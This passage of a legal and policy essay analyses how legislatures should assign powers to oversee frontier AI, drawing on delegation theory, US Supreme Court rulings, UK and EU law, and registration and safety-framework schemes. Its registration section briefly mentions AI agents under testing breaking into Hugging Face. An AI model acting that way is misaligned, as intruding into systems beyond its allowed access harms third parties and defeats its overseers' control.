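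An AI office might have to process incident reports within 30 days and also judge whether developers' safety frameworks would prevent a disaster. A congressional committee can count the reports processed late, but it can't easily tell whether the office judges safety frameworks well, because in most years there will be no disaster either way. If committee members praise the director for processing reports quickly, staff will tend to spend their time on that. The theory predicts that a single office with both jobs will judge frameworks badly unless legislators refrain from rewarding fast processing.

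Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, adds that public bodies often have several goals without agreement on their relative importance, and no similar body against which to judge their performance. A national AI office would face both difficulties. We can compare a state with poor road safety to its neighbours, but a country has only one office supervising the same few frontier developers.

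Officials also work to build a reputation, since promotions and outside job offers depend on it. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models this motive and finds that officials have weaker incentives when their agency pursues several missions. Their incentives are weaker still when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy. The June draft of the Great American AI Act fits this pattern, since it gave CAISI a mixed list of duties and little power to compel anyone, though its drafters may simply have preferred voluntary standards.

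These results favour clearly defined tasks, but defining a power by task doesn't guarantee that a focused agency will hold it, because a governor can give a well-defined task to a department that already has ten others. A legislature can get focus more reliably by naming an agency with a narrow remit, much as Congress did when it split the Atomic Energy Commission.

Splitting tasks between agencies can also hurt performance. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) examines the reforms that followed the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the US housing collapse, which were meant to give each agency a sharper focus. In its formal model, competing missions harm performance, but one agency with two missions can still do better than two separate agencies if the work behind the missions needs close coordination. Frontier AI may need such coordination, because the engineers who test a model know which incident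 reports should cause alarm, and the official who can halt the model needs to hear from them quickly. The argument for combining tasks is weaker for promoting AI exports, which involves little of the same work.

### Giving two bodies the same task

Legislatures sometimes give one task to two bodies, deliberately or by accident. The usual defence of this overlap comes from engineering. Gersen gives the example of cars, which have both seat belts and airbags, and neither alone would be enough in many accidents.

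Adding a second monitor can reduce the share of violations caught if each monitor relaxes because it expects the other to catch what it misses. Suppose two monitors work independently and each catches 70% of violations. Both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so together they catch 91%. But if each relaxes and catches only 45%, both miss 0.55 × 0.55, or 30.25%, so together they catch 69.75%. The government then pays for two monitors but catches slightly fewer violations than it would with one that did its job properly. In the formal model in *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005), adding people to a check can likewise make it less reliable because each relies on the others.

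Two monitors still catch more violations than one unless each relaxes so much that its detection rate falls by more than a third. For frontier AI, the weaker part of the calculation is the assumption that the monitors detect violations independently, because two agencies may rely on the same test results from the same developer. If 20% of violations leave no trace in anything the developer hands over, each monitor could still catch 70% of all violations, but together they would catch only about 79%, even if neither relaxed. A second monitor would add much more if it ran its own tests or got information from different people.

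In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) drops the fixed detection rates and models agencies that choose their own policies and effort. In his model, using several agencies helps the principal when their preferences differ from its own. It helps less if even one agency's preferences are close to the principal's, because each agency may then leave the work to the others, and several can achieve less than one. The principal may not need a second agency if it can credibly threaten to take the task away from the first.

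Ting's result supports overlap when Congress distrusts the administration. The July FRONTIER bill would allow some overlap by letting state attorneys general opt in to help enforce it. But in Ting's model, the principal, here Congress, decides how many agencies share a task. Congress would not decide how many states opted in, and if none did, federal officials would have no second monitor to back them up.

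Overlap has other advantages. Gersen notes that an industry must spend more to capture several agencies than one, which matters when companies have as much money as frontier developers. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, argues that agencies with overlapping roles and different levels of capacity can help voters hold politicians to account, even though the arrangement looks wasteful. But two agencies can reach different verdicts on the same facts, as bank examiners do when they rate the same bank differently. If one agency told a developer that its model was safe and another told it the opposite, the developer would have good reason to complain.

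Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that agencies can limit such conflicts by coordinating, without losing the competition and accountability that overlap provides. But too much coordination would undo part of that benefit. If two AI monitors agreed to share a single test report, they would again miss the same violations.

Gersen also points out that researchers have studied gaps much less than overlaps, although vague wording can produce either. An ambitious agency might claim a vaguely assigned task before its rivals do, while agencies that expect more trouble than reward from supervising frontier AI would leave the task alone.

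### Controlling an agency through its procedures

A legislature that can't specify what officials should decide can still set the procedures they must follow. In the late 1980s, the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll argued that deadlines, public comment periods and rules about who must be consulted give legislators a form of control over officials. Such procedures slow officials down enough for outsiders to see what they are planning, and they guarantee certain groups a hearing. This lets legislators "stack the deck" in favour of the interests they wanted the law to serve.

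Procedures also reduce the work of oversight. Epstein and O'Halloran describe two ways for legislators to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, they hold hearings and search for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for an affected group to complain. Fire alarm oversight takes much less work, but it succeeds only if the affected group can see what the agency is doing and will tell the legislature.

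The theory predicts that Congress would give an AI agency wide discretion over the substance of its rules but prescribe in detail how it makes them. This holds for both kinds of grant, since a statute can attach a comment period to a task as easily as to a named agency. But groups that want to raise an alarm need to know which officials to watch. If several bodies might hold the power, each group must follow all of them, which favours groups with large budgets.

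Agencies do not always respond as the theory predicts. Gersen cites research on the US Health Care Financing Administration, which sought public comments on a new way of paying doctors. Officials responded more to physicians who expected to lose income than to those the reform was meant to help. Gersen concludes that procedures clearly affect policy, but not always in a direction legislators can predict.

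For frontier AI, the weakest assumption is that somebody will alert legislators when an agency is too lenient. People living near a factory can see and smell its pollution, but almost nobody outside a developer can see a worrying test result. Developers can follow every step of a rulemaking and will complain if the rules are too strict, so legislators would hear mainly that kind of complaint. They could correct this by protecting the employees who see the test results, so the lack of a whistleblower channel in the July FRONTIER bill is a larger flaw than it might appear.

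### Compromise with opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that many of the people who design an agency want it to fail, whereas the theories so far treat the legislature as a single actor that wants its agency to work well. A bill's supporters usually need votes from its opponents, and opponents who can't defeat the bill will bargain over the agency's structure. They may ask for divided authority, slow procedures, weak enforcement powers or a small budget. Supporters also have a reason to limit the agency, because their opponents may one day run it.

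US workplace safety law came out of such a bargain. In 1970 trade unions wanted the Secretary of Labor to write and enforce the rules, while business groups wanted independent bodies to do much of the work. Congress had the Secretary write and enforce the rules and a separate commission hear disputes. The Secretary and the commission later disagreed about what a regulation meant, and the Supreme Court had to decide whose reading should prevail.

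On Moe's account, any federal AI law passed under divided government will probably split powers among several holders and combine an ambitious purpose with limited means. The July FRONTIER bill already looks like this. It authorises no funding for the new office, and the Under Secretary can't halt a model. But hurried drafting could leave the same gaps, so the text alone doesn't show that anyone bargained for them.

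Moe's theory works best where each side knows what it wants, as unions and employers did in 1970. Positions on AI are harder to predict. A developer might oppose a strong federal office because of the rules it could write, or support one because a federal law would replace a growing number of different state laws. If some of the largest companies want a capable regulator, the office could end up stronger than Moe's theory suggests.

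### Binding the next majority

A legislature may also delegate because it doesn't trust its successors. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, argued that politicians struggle to make credible promises because the next majority can reverse the current one's decisions. They can solve this by giving power to a body that neither majority controls. For example, a government's promise of low inflation is more believable if an independent central bank sets interest rates, because the government can't then change them itself before an election.

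This reverses the ally principle. An agency that always followed the current legislature's wishes would also follow the next one's, so it could not help a legislature keep a promise. Majone compared the holder of such a power to a trustee, who must serve the trust's purpose and need not obey the person who set it up.

A formal model by Sasso shows how delegation can work as insurance. A legislator either sets policy directly or leaves it to an expert, and then may lose an election to someone with different views. If the legislator set the policy directly, the successor replaces it. An expert can choose a policy, and improve its quality, so that both legislators would rather keep it. The first legislator gives up some control today to avoid a much worse result later. Gersen cites consistent evidence from US states, where legislatures facing more political uncertainty made more use of boards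 insulated from political control.

A majority that expected to lose power would therefore name an agency in the statute, give its leaders fixed terms and protect its funding. It would avoid defining powers by task, because that lets the next president or governor choose who holds them. The July FRONTIER bill names an office but sets no term for the person who runs it, so it would bind a future administration only weakly.

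Insulating an agency from political pressure makes most sense when legislators know which policy they want to protect. Central banks can pursue stable prices for decades because the goal hardly changes. Goals for frontier AI are less settled, and compute thresholds go out of date. Even a well-insulated agency could have no power over a dangerous model if its task was tied to a compute threshold and the model fell below it. A broader remit would avoid that problem, but the agency's independence would then protect however its leaders chose to use that remit.

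## How courts treat the two kinds of grant

A legislative majority can draft a law carefully and still fail to make its AI agency outlast the next election, because judges decide how much power the agency received and who controls it. Those decisions sometimes depend on the task the legislature described and sometimes on the agency it named. Most of the recent rulings come from US federal courts, and several have changed what Congress can achieve by naming an agency.

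### How much Congress may delegate

The US Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and under the "nondelegation doctrine" Congress may not hand that power to anyone else. It may let others carry out its laws, but only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court explained that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the power it grants.

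The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies but set no numerical limit. The challengers argued that a law raising money this way needed a numerical cap or an equivalent limit. The majority replied that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because Congress had also specified who should benefit and which services qualified. It added that a statute could contain a cap and still give an agency boundless power under that cap.

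This reasoning matters for AI bills because they rely heavily on numbers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which models a law covers, but not what an agency should do about them. The majority also accepted that Congress could let subsidised services "evolve" with technology, as long as the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. Congress could probably let an AI agency update a compute threshold on the same basis, if the statute specified which dangers the threshold was meant to capture.

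Statutes rarely fail this test, and the Supreme Court has not struck one down for giving a public body too little guidance since 1935. A statute would probably survive if it gave an Office of AI Safety a remit to protect the public against serious harm and a power to demand information for that purpose. A power to take "any action it considers necessary" would be riskier. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, all three main opinions in the FCC case stressed proportionality, meaning that a larger power needs tighter limits.

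It makes little difference here whether a grant names who holds the power. When the Court adopted the test in 1928, it referred generally to instructions for "the person or body authorized" to act. A functional grant usually has an advantage because its drafter has already described the action and often the conditions for taking it.

Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately that the type of agency receiving a power could matter. He treated a grant to an ordinary executive agency as a grant to the President, who supervises it, but saw serious constitutional problems in giving policymaking power to an agency outside the President's control. SCOTUSblog noted that he left open whether he would have voted differently if the FCC were such an agency. A ruling a year later on who may fire commissioners removed much of the basis for his concern.

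### Old powers used on new technology

Even a valid delegation may not include the power an official claims. Under the "major questions doctrine", judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before they read a statute as granting a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that those words did not give the agency the power to force a national shift away from coal.

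In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six Supreme Court Justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not give the President power to impose tariffs. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency, and President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. The Act's long list of presidential powers never mentions tariffs or duties, and no earlier president had used the Act to impose any.

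According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the Court split three ways. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for emergencies. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation and saw no need for the doctrine. The other three justices dissented. A president who relies on a vague old statute can therefore lose even before judges who dislike the doctrine.

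The Biden administration had already applied an old power to frontier AI. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their training runs, security measures and safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces this requirement mainly to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Requiring reports on an "ongoing basis" was new. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

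Nobody had challenged the order in court when the institute wrote its memorandum, so the comparison with the tariff case is hypothetical. The reporting rule looks fairly safe because Congress did grant a power to collect information, and reporting costs developers little compared with the trillions of dollars at stake in the tariffs. The unusual pattern of use would count against the rule, but probably not enough to defeat it.

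The same Act gives the President power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. The institute considered whether the government could use this power as a partial licensing system, by reserving scarce AI chips for companies that met its safety conditions. It thought this unprecedented and unlikely, since no administration had allocated anything under the Act since the Cold War. A court might well decide that the government was using a supply statute to create a national licensing system. The government could point to the word "allocate" in the Act, an argument from explicit wording that it lacked in the tariff case.

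Similar doubts could arise over the government's use of export controls on AI models in 2026.

Naming an agency can make a major questions problem worse. In *West Virginia*, the Court thought it unlikely that Congress would leave the country's mix of energy sources to an environmental regulator with no particular expertise in electricity policy. A communications regulator that claimed power over frontier models because they run on networks could face the same objection. A clause that describes the act, such as "may order a developer to suspend a model for 30 days", avoids most of this problem, even if the power's holder is not an obvious choice. The July FRONTIER bill describes emergency orders this way, so the Secretary of Commerce would not need to infer that power from a general remit.

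### Who decides what the statute means

For forty years, naming an agency in a statute also gave it an advantage in disputes over what the statute meant. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that Congress had charged it with administering. Suppose a law required developers to report any "serious loss of control" without defining the phrase. If the statute named one AI office, a judge would normally have accepted that office's reasonable definition.

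The case for deference was weaker when several agencies shared a statute, because they could interpret it differently and a judge could hardly defer to them all. Courts usually refused deference on laws that bind the whole government, such as the Freedom of Information Act, and disagreed about laws that only a few agencies shared. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court interpreted a health insurance law itself, partly because the agency involved was the tax authority, which lacked expertise in health insurance policy.

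Congress could also divide the work so that only one body's reading counted. The Supreme Court settled the clash between the Secretary of Labor and the workplace safety commission this way in 1991, giving priority to the Secretary's reading of the Secretary's own rules. The Court reasoned that the official who writes and enforces the rules sees more of the problems they cause than a commission that hears only contested cases.

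*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Judges must now use their own judgement to find the best reading of a statute. They may still give weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned, consistent and based on experience, but they need not adopt it. When two AI agencies disagree about what a statute means, a judge can consider both views and still choose a different reading.

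Agencies keep more freedom where Congress expressly gives them a choice. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may authorise an agency to define a term or fill in details, and a court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned properly. The July FRONTIER bill makes such a grant by requiring the Under Secretary to set criteria for when a change to a model is "significant". A developer could argue that the criteria were irrational or went beyond the bill, but would find it harder to win just by proposing a better definition.

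Drafters can therefore no longer rely on an agency's name to settle what a vague phrase means. They can add "as the Office defines by rule" to either kind of grant. In a functional grant, however, no one can write that definition until the holder of the power has been chosen, and courts may have to interpret the phrase without it in the meantime.

### Whom the President controls

Majone's theory of credible promises depends on a holder that neither the current majority nor the next one can control. Congress long tried to create such holders by setting up commissions whose members served fixed terms and whom the President could fire only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved the arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive.

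In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners from the FTC because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court Justices sided with the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution places executive power in one person, who must be able to remove those who exercise it for him.

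The decision depends on the tasks the agency performs. Roberts listed three that made the FTC executive: writing rules with the force of law, investigating businesses and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court. Any serious AI regulator would do at least one of these things. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) had separately limited the use of in-house cases to impose penalties. The President can apparently fire commissioners at will if they enforce a law against private companies, even if Congress calls their commission independent and gives it five members.

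The Supreme Court left some room for protecting members of less powerful bodies from dismissal. Roberts cited an earlier case that treated investigating and informing as possible aids to Congress's own work. An AI accident board that studied incidents and published findings, without power to order or punish anyone, might therefore keep members whom the President cannot freely dismiss. But the Court did not say where the boundary lies, and a power to compel answers from developers could cost the members that protection.

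The Federal Reserve, the usual American example of a credible trustee, fared better. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, upheld its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling, in which the administration lost because it had not let the governor argue her case. On either account, the ruling would help a new AI commission little, because the commission would have no historical link to the early national banks.

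Three Justices dissented in *Slaughter*. Justice Sotomayor argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, and that the majority had not explained why its reasoning did not extend to the Federal Reserve. Her criticism matters for AI because Congress may want to create a new body whose work is partly advisory and partly coercive, and the majority gave little guidance on how to classify such a body.

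Commissions survive the ruling. In earlier cases the Court struck down the unlawful protection and left the agency's powers in place, and Roberts indicated that it would normally keep doing so. Congress might dislike this result, since it may have granted those powers only because it expected the agency to be independent. For a new AI commission, Congress could provide that the licensing power lapses if a court strikes down the members' protection.

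The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress still has, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a requirement for more than a bare majority. If a five-member AI commission had three members from the President's party and needed four votes for any order, those three would need support from at least one of the other two. But if the President fired the other two, the remaining three could not issue any order, even in an emergency. Such voting rules protect developers from a harsh president much better than they protect the public from a lenient one.

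### Can the President make the Secretary's decision?

The power to fire an official is different from the power to make that official's decisions. Many statutes assign a decision to "the Secretary" and do not mention the President. If the Secretary of Commerce refused to halt a dangerous model, could the President issue the order, or direct the Secretary to issue it?

Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that when Congress gives a power to a cabinet secretary, it usually leaves the President free to direct how that power is used. Congress knows that secretaries are the President's subordinates, so unless it says otherwise, it presumably expects the President to direct them as usual. She drew the opposite conclusion for independent commissions, because Congress had deliberately put distance between them and the President. Her argument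 was about how to read statutes, so on her view Congress could reserve a decision for the secretary by making that clear.

The law professor Kevin Stack replied in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006) that Congress writes such grants in several ways. Some name the President, some name an official alone, and some name an official who must act with the President's approval or under the President's direction. The words about approval or direction would be redundant if every grant to an official already let the President direct the result. Stack concluded that the President has legal authority to direct the decision only where Congress has granted it.

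Stack has the better evidence from the wording of statutes. Kagan plausibly answers that Congress drafts statutes over many decades and through many committees, so a phrase in one may be there for emphasis and imply nothing about the others. The Supreme Court cited Kagan's article in *Slaughter*, but for a different point, that insulating agencies from the President tends to increase Congress's influence over them. Kagan joined the dissent. The ruling settles who may fire a commissioner but leaves open who may sign a secretary's order, although its emphasis on presidential control makes Kagan's reading easier to defend.

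Suppose the Secretary of Commerce has halted a model under the July FRONTIER bill and the President wants it back on the market. On Kagan's reading, the President can order the Secretary to lift the halt. On Stack's, the decision legally remains the Secretary's, so the President would have to dismiss a Secretary who refuses and find a replacement who agrees. The President may well succeed either way, but a public dismissal shows Congress who wanted the model released, while a private instruction may leave only the Secretary's signature on the record.

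Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by writing "the Secretary, at the direction of the President" or by giving the power directly to the President. A functional grant that lets the President choose the holder leaves less room for dispute, because a president who dislikes one holder's decisions can usually designate another.

### Who may hold the office

The Constitution also controls how federal officials get their jobs. The President must nominate "principal officers", such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior officers", whose work a superior directs and supervises. The July FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security, which is lawful only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer.

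In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an inferior officer may not make decisions for the executive branch that no Senate-confirmed official can review. The case concerned patent judges whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed and who could cancel patents with no possibility of such review. The Court fixed the problem by allowing the confirmed director of the Patent and Trademark Office to review the judges' decisions.

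In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court approved a similar-looking body, a panel of health experts that recommends preventive services, which most insurers must then cover without charge. Congress had asked for the panel to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Six Justices still held that its members were inferior officers, because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove them at will and could block a recommendation before it took effect.

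These cases make the Secretary's supervision of the Under Secretary for AI Security essential. The July bill would have the Under Secretary write binding rules, license the private bodies that assess developers (IVOs) and rule on objections to blacked-out reports. If the Secretary can reverse those decisions, the appointment is probably valid. If a later draft made them final to keep politics out, a developer that lost a ruling could challenge the appointment. Trahan's November revision would avoid this problem by having a Senate-confirmed head.

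The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide in *Slaughter* whether the President can directly remove an inferior officer whom a department head appointed. That question would also arise for an Under Secretary whom the Secretary appointed. Until a court answers it, a president who wanted the Under Secretary removed would be safer asking the Secretary to do it.

These rules apply even when a statute does not name who holds a power. In *Braidwood*, Congress had told the head of a health agency to "convene" the panel but had not plainly said who should appoint its members. The majority read that provision together with a 1966 reorganisation plan and concluded that the Secretary had the appointment power. The dissenters thought Congress had not clearly given the Secretary that power. A federal AI statute that described a testing panel without saying who appoints its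 members could lead to the same dispute.

Congress can more safely let the President give the task to someone who already holds office. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Court held that military officers did not need a second appointment to become military judges. A president could probably likewise assign AI monitoring to a confirmed official at Commerce or Energy, particularly if the new duties resembled the old ones. The federal Appointments Clause does not bind state legislatures, so they have more freedom, although their own constitutions may impose similar rules.

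### Whether a holder may pass its power on

Agency heads cannot make every decision personally, so US courts presume that they may subdelegate to staff. The presumption does not extend to recipients outside the agency. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the FCC had let state commissions decide when telephone companies had to share parts of their networks with competitors, a decision Congress had given to the FCC. A federal appeals court held that an agency may not give its decisions to outsiders, even other public bodies, unless Congress has authorised it.

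The judges were concerned about accountability. If the FCC could let fifty state commissions decide, the FCC and the commissions could blame each other for a bad result. The commissions also might not share the FCC's national perspective. An agency may still ask outsiders for facts or advice. It may also make a state's approval a condition of its own, if the condition is reasonable and the two decisions are closely related.

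An institutional grant therefore decides both who holds the power and who counts as an outsider. If Congress gave AI testing to the Commerce Department, the department could assign it to any of its own teams, but could not simply let California decide which models were safe. A statute that let the President choose any suitable body would provide the authorisation that the FCC lacked, but the chosen body would still need permission to pass the decision to someone else.

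A grant to "the President" works much like a functional grant, because a general statute lets presidents assign their powers to department heads and other confirmed officials. The Institute for Law & AI reports that presidents have given six agencies the Defense Production Act's power to prioritise contracts and allocate resources. But for some subsidies under the same Act, Congress required the President to make certain findings personally. A legislature can therefore leave open who performs most of a task and still name the person who must make its most serious decision.

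Private delegates face stricter limits. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it approved a revised scheme in which coal companies proposed prices to a government agency. The Court relied on the 1940 decision when it upheld the FCC's use of a private company to run its subsidy fund. The company estimated how much money the fund would need, and the FCC could change the estimate before setting the charge.

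Challengers complained that the FCC "rubber-stamped" the company's figures. The Court answered that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, and that it did not matter how readily the agency gave it. This sets a fairly low standard for IVOs under the FRONTIER bill. An IVO may examine a company, write a report and alert the Secretary. If an IVO could keep a model off the market and no official could overrule it, the scheme would look much more like the one the Court rejected in 1936.

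Under this low standard, an official who approves every IVO report without reading it may satisfy the Constitution, but is then responsible for judgements that only the IVO understood. Congress could require the official to publish reasons for accepting a report, so that a committee could at least question those reasons.

### Passing power on in Britain and the EU

In *Carltona*, the 1943 case that lets civil servants use a minister's powers, a company challenged the wartime requisition of its food factory because an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could not personally handle thousands of such decisions. It upheld the requisition because the official had acted in the minister's name and the minister remained answerable to Parliament.

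Parliament can require a minister to make a decision personally, and courts sometimes infer that it did. In *R v. Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had approved the detention order, but the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally. A British statute on frontier AI could likewise let officials demand test results but require the Secretary of State to decide personally whether to order a halt to a model.

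The *Carltona* principle applies because the official and the minister belong to the same department. If Parliament turned the AI Security Institute into a corporation with its own board, the principle would not normally apply, and Parliament would have to give the Institute powers directly or authorise the minister to delegate them.

EU law similarly limits what the European Commission may delegate. In *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged charges set by private-law bodies that managed a scrap-metal scheme. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had delegated the scheme to them. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can strictly review, but not a wide discretion to make policy. Delegating that discretion would transfer responsibility to a body the treaty had not made responsible.

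The court relaxed this position in the short-selling case, *United Kingdom v. Parliament and Council* (2014). EU legislators had allowed an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Britain argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The court upheld the power because the legislators had limited it closely. The agency could act only against a threat to markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had failed to deal with it. It also had to consult other bodies, and its measures lapsed unless it renewed them.

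The AI Office largely avoids the *Meroni* problem because it is part of the Commission. The problem would return if EU legislators created a separate AI agency. They could let it suspend a model in an emergency, but the short-selling case suggests they would need to define what counts as an emergency, what evidence is required and how long the suspension can last. A broad instruction to keep Europeans safe from AI would be much harder to defend. A drafter who gives power to an agency outside the Commission therefore has reason to describe its task as well as name it.

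### Whether accountability law follows the body or the task

Rules on open records and judicial review apply only to certain bodies, so a legislature that moves a task from one body to another may also change the public's rights. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to follow set procedures and lets people sue over their decisions. A team's title does not settle whether it is an agency, because the Act broadly defines the term as each "authority" of the federal government, though it excludes Congress and the courts.

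In *Soucie v. David* (1971), citizens asked the White House's Office of Science and Technology for a report on supersonic aircraft. The government argued that the office merely advised the President. The appeals court looked at the office's tasks and found that it also evaluated federal research programmes with substantial independent authority. That made it an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. An office whose only job was to advise and assist the President would have been exempt, and Congress later adopted much the same distinction.

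A White House group on AI might or might not count as an agency. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the same court held that President Reagan's task force on regulation was not an agency, although it reviewed the work of agencies. The court considered how close the task force was to the President, what authority it had received and whether it had a separate structure. Journalists may have no right to the Super Intelligence Force's files if it only advises, but *Soucie* would give them a reasonable argument for access if it began directing government tests of frontier models on its own authority.

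Grants to the President personally create a larger exception. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies can still argue that a president exceeded a statute, as the businesses in the tariff case did, but they cannot challenge the decision under the Act as poorly reasoned. Lower courts have disagreed about whether the exception also covers an agency using powers the President has delegated to it. A developer facing a halt order would therefore prefer a statute that gave the power to the Secretary.

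British courts can look past a body's legal form when deciding whether to review its decisions. In the 1980s, the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers policed company takeovers without statutory power. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel's decisions because it performed a public function with government support and its decisions had serious consequences for companies, though the challenge failed. The court later refused to review the Jockey Club, which runs no part of a government scheme and whose authority over racehorse owners comes from their agreement.

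Section 6(3)(b) of the Human Rights Act 1998 uses a test of function to define public authorities, which include any person "certain of whose functions are functions of a public nature". The phrase has proved hard to apply. In *YL v. Birmingham City Council* (2007), the House of Lords held by three to two that a private care home was not performing a public function when it housed a resident at a council's expense. Parliament reversed the result for many such residents the next year, but it left the court's reasoning in place for other contractors.

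The Freedom of Information Act 2000 instead covers listed bodies, bodies that ministers add by order, and companies that public authorities own, so a body's functions alone do not bring it under the Act. The AI Security Institute is covered because it is part of a government department, and departments are on the list. When the government created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, it left the agency off the list.

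If Parliament let private testers decide whether frontier models met a legal safety standard, a developer whose model failed could probably seek judicial review under *Datafin*. Someone whose rights the tester infringed might also have a claim under the Human Rights Act. But the tester could lawfully refuse a journalist's request for its results until a minister added it to the list of bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act.

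## Monitoring: who may demand information from developers

Governments learn most of what they know about frontier models from the companies that build them. A monitoring law must therefore specify what information developers have to provide and which officials will read it. Monitoring ranges from keeping a list of companies to testing their models, and the more ambitious kinds need stronger legal powers and more expert staff.

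### Registration

Whoever registers developers needs a secure database, a few clerks and a law that obliges developers to file. The job requires no security clearances and hardly any engineers, so a legislature could describe the task and let almost any competent office do it.

New York gave the task to its Department of Financial Services (DFS), which normally supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with DFS before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement identifies the company and, if it is privately held, its owners. Developers share the scheme's running costs. The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require similar filings with the Under Secretary, who would publish a list of registered developers.

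These filings describe the company and contain almost nothing about its models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for a register of the models themselves, on the grounds that officials can't regulate what they can't see. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but they can't rebuild the largest AI models in their own laboratories, and developers keep their methods secret.

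In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. Developers would report how much computing power and data they used in training, where the data came from, which safety tests they ran, and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. They would face penalties for false or incomplete answers but wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The three suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because governments lacked knowledge about models beyond that level, but did not claim that danger began there.

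Hadfield calls registration legal infrastructure because other rules depend on it. Tax officials, for example, needed records of who held each plot of land before they could tax it. She wants the registry's staff to build technical expertise so that the registry can become the "seed crystal" of any regulator that the evidence later justifies. A legislature that took her advice could define one narrow task now and postpone deciding an agency's wider remit.

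However, the choice of holder matters much more because her proposal would require businesses that buy AI services to check that a model had a valid registration, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. If officials suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model, so the registrar would need engineers to judge the danger and a senior official to answer for the decision. Buyers' checks would also miss models that have no buyers yet, such as the agents OpenAI was still testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

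### Published safety frameworks

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish a safety framework. An office with no engineers can check that a company has published one and reviewed it within the past year. Judging whether the framework would prevent a disaster requires people who understand the models.

How much judgement the holder needs depends on how the legislature writes the duty. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Almost any inspector could check compliance, but the protocol would soon go out of date, and companies might treat it as a formality. A principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, adapts better to new technology but costs more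 to enforce.

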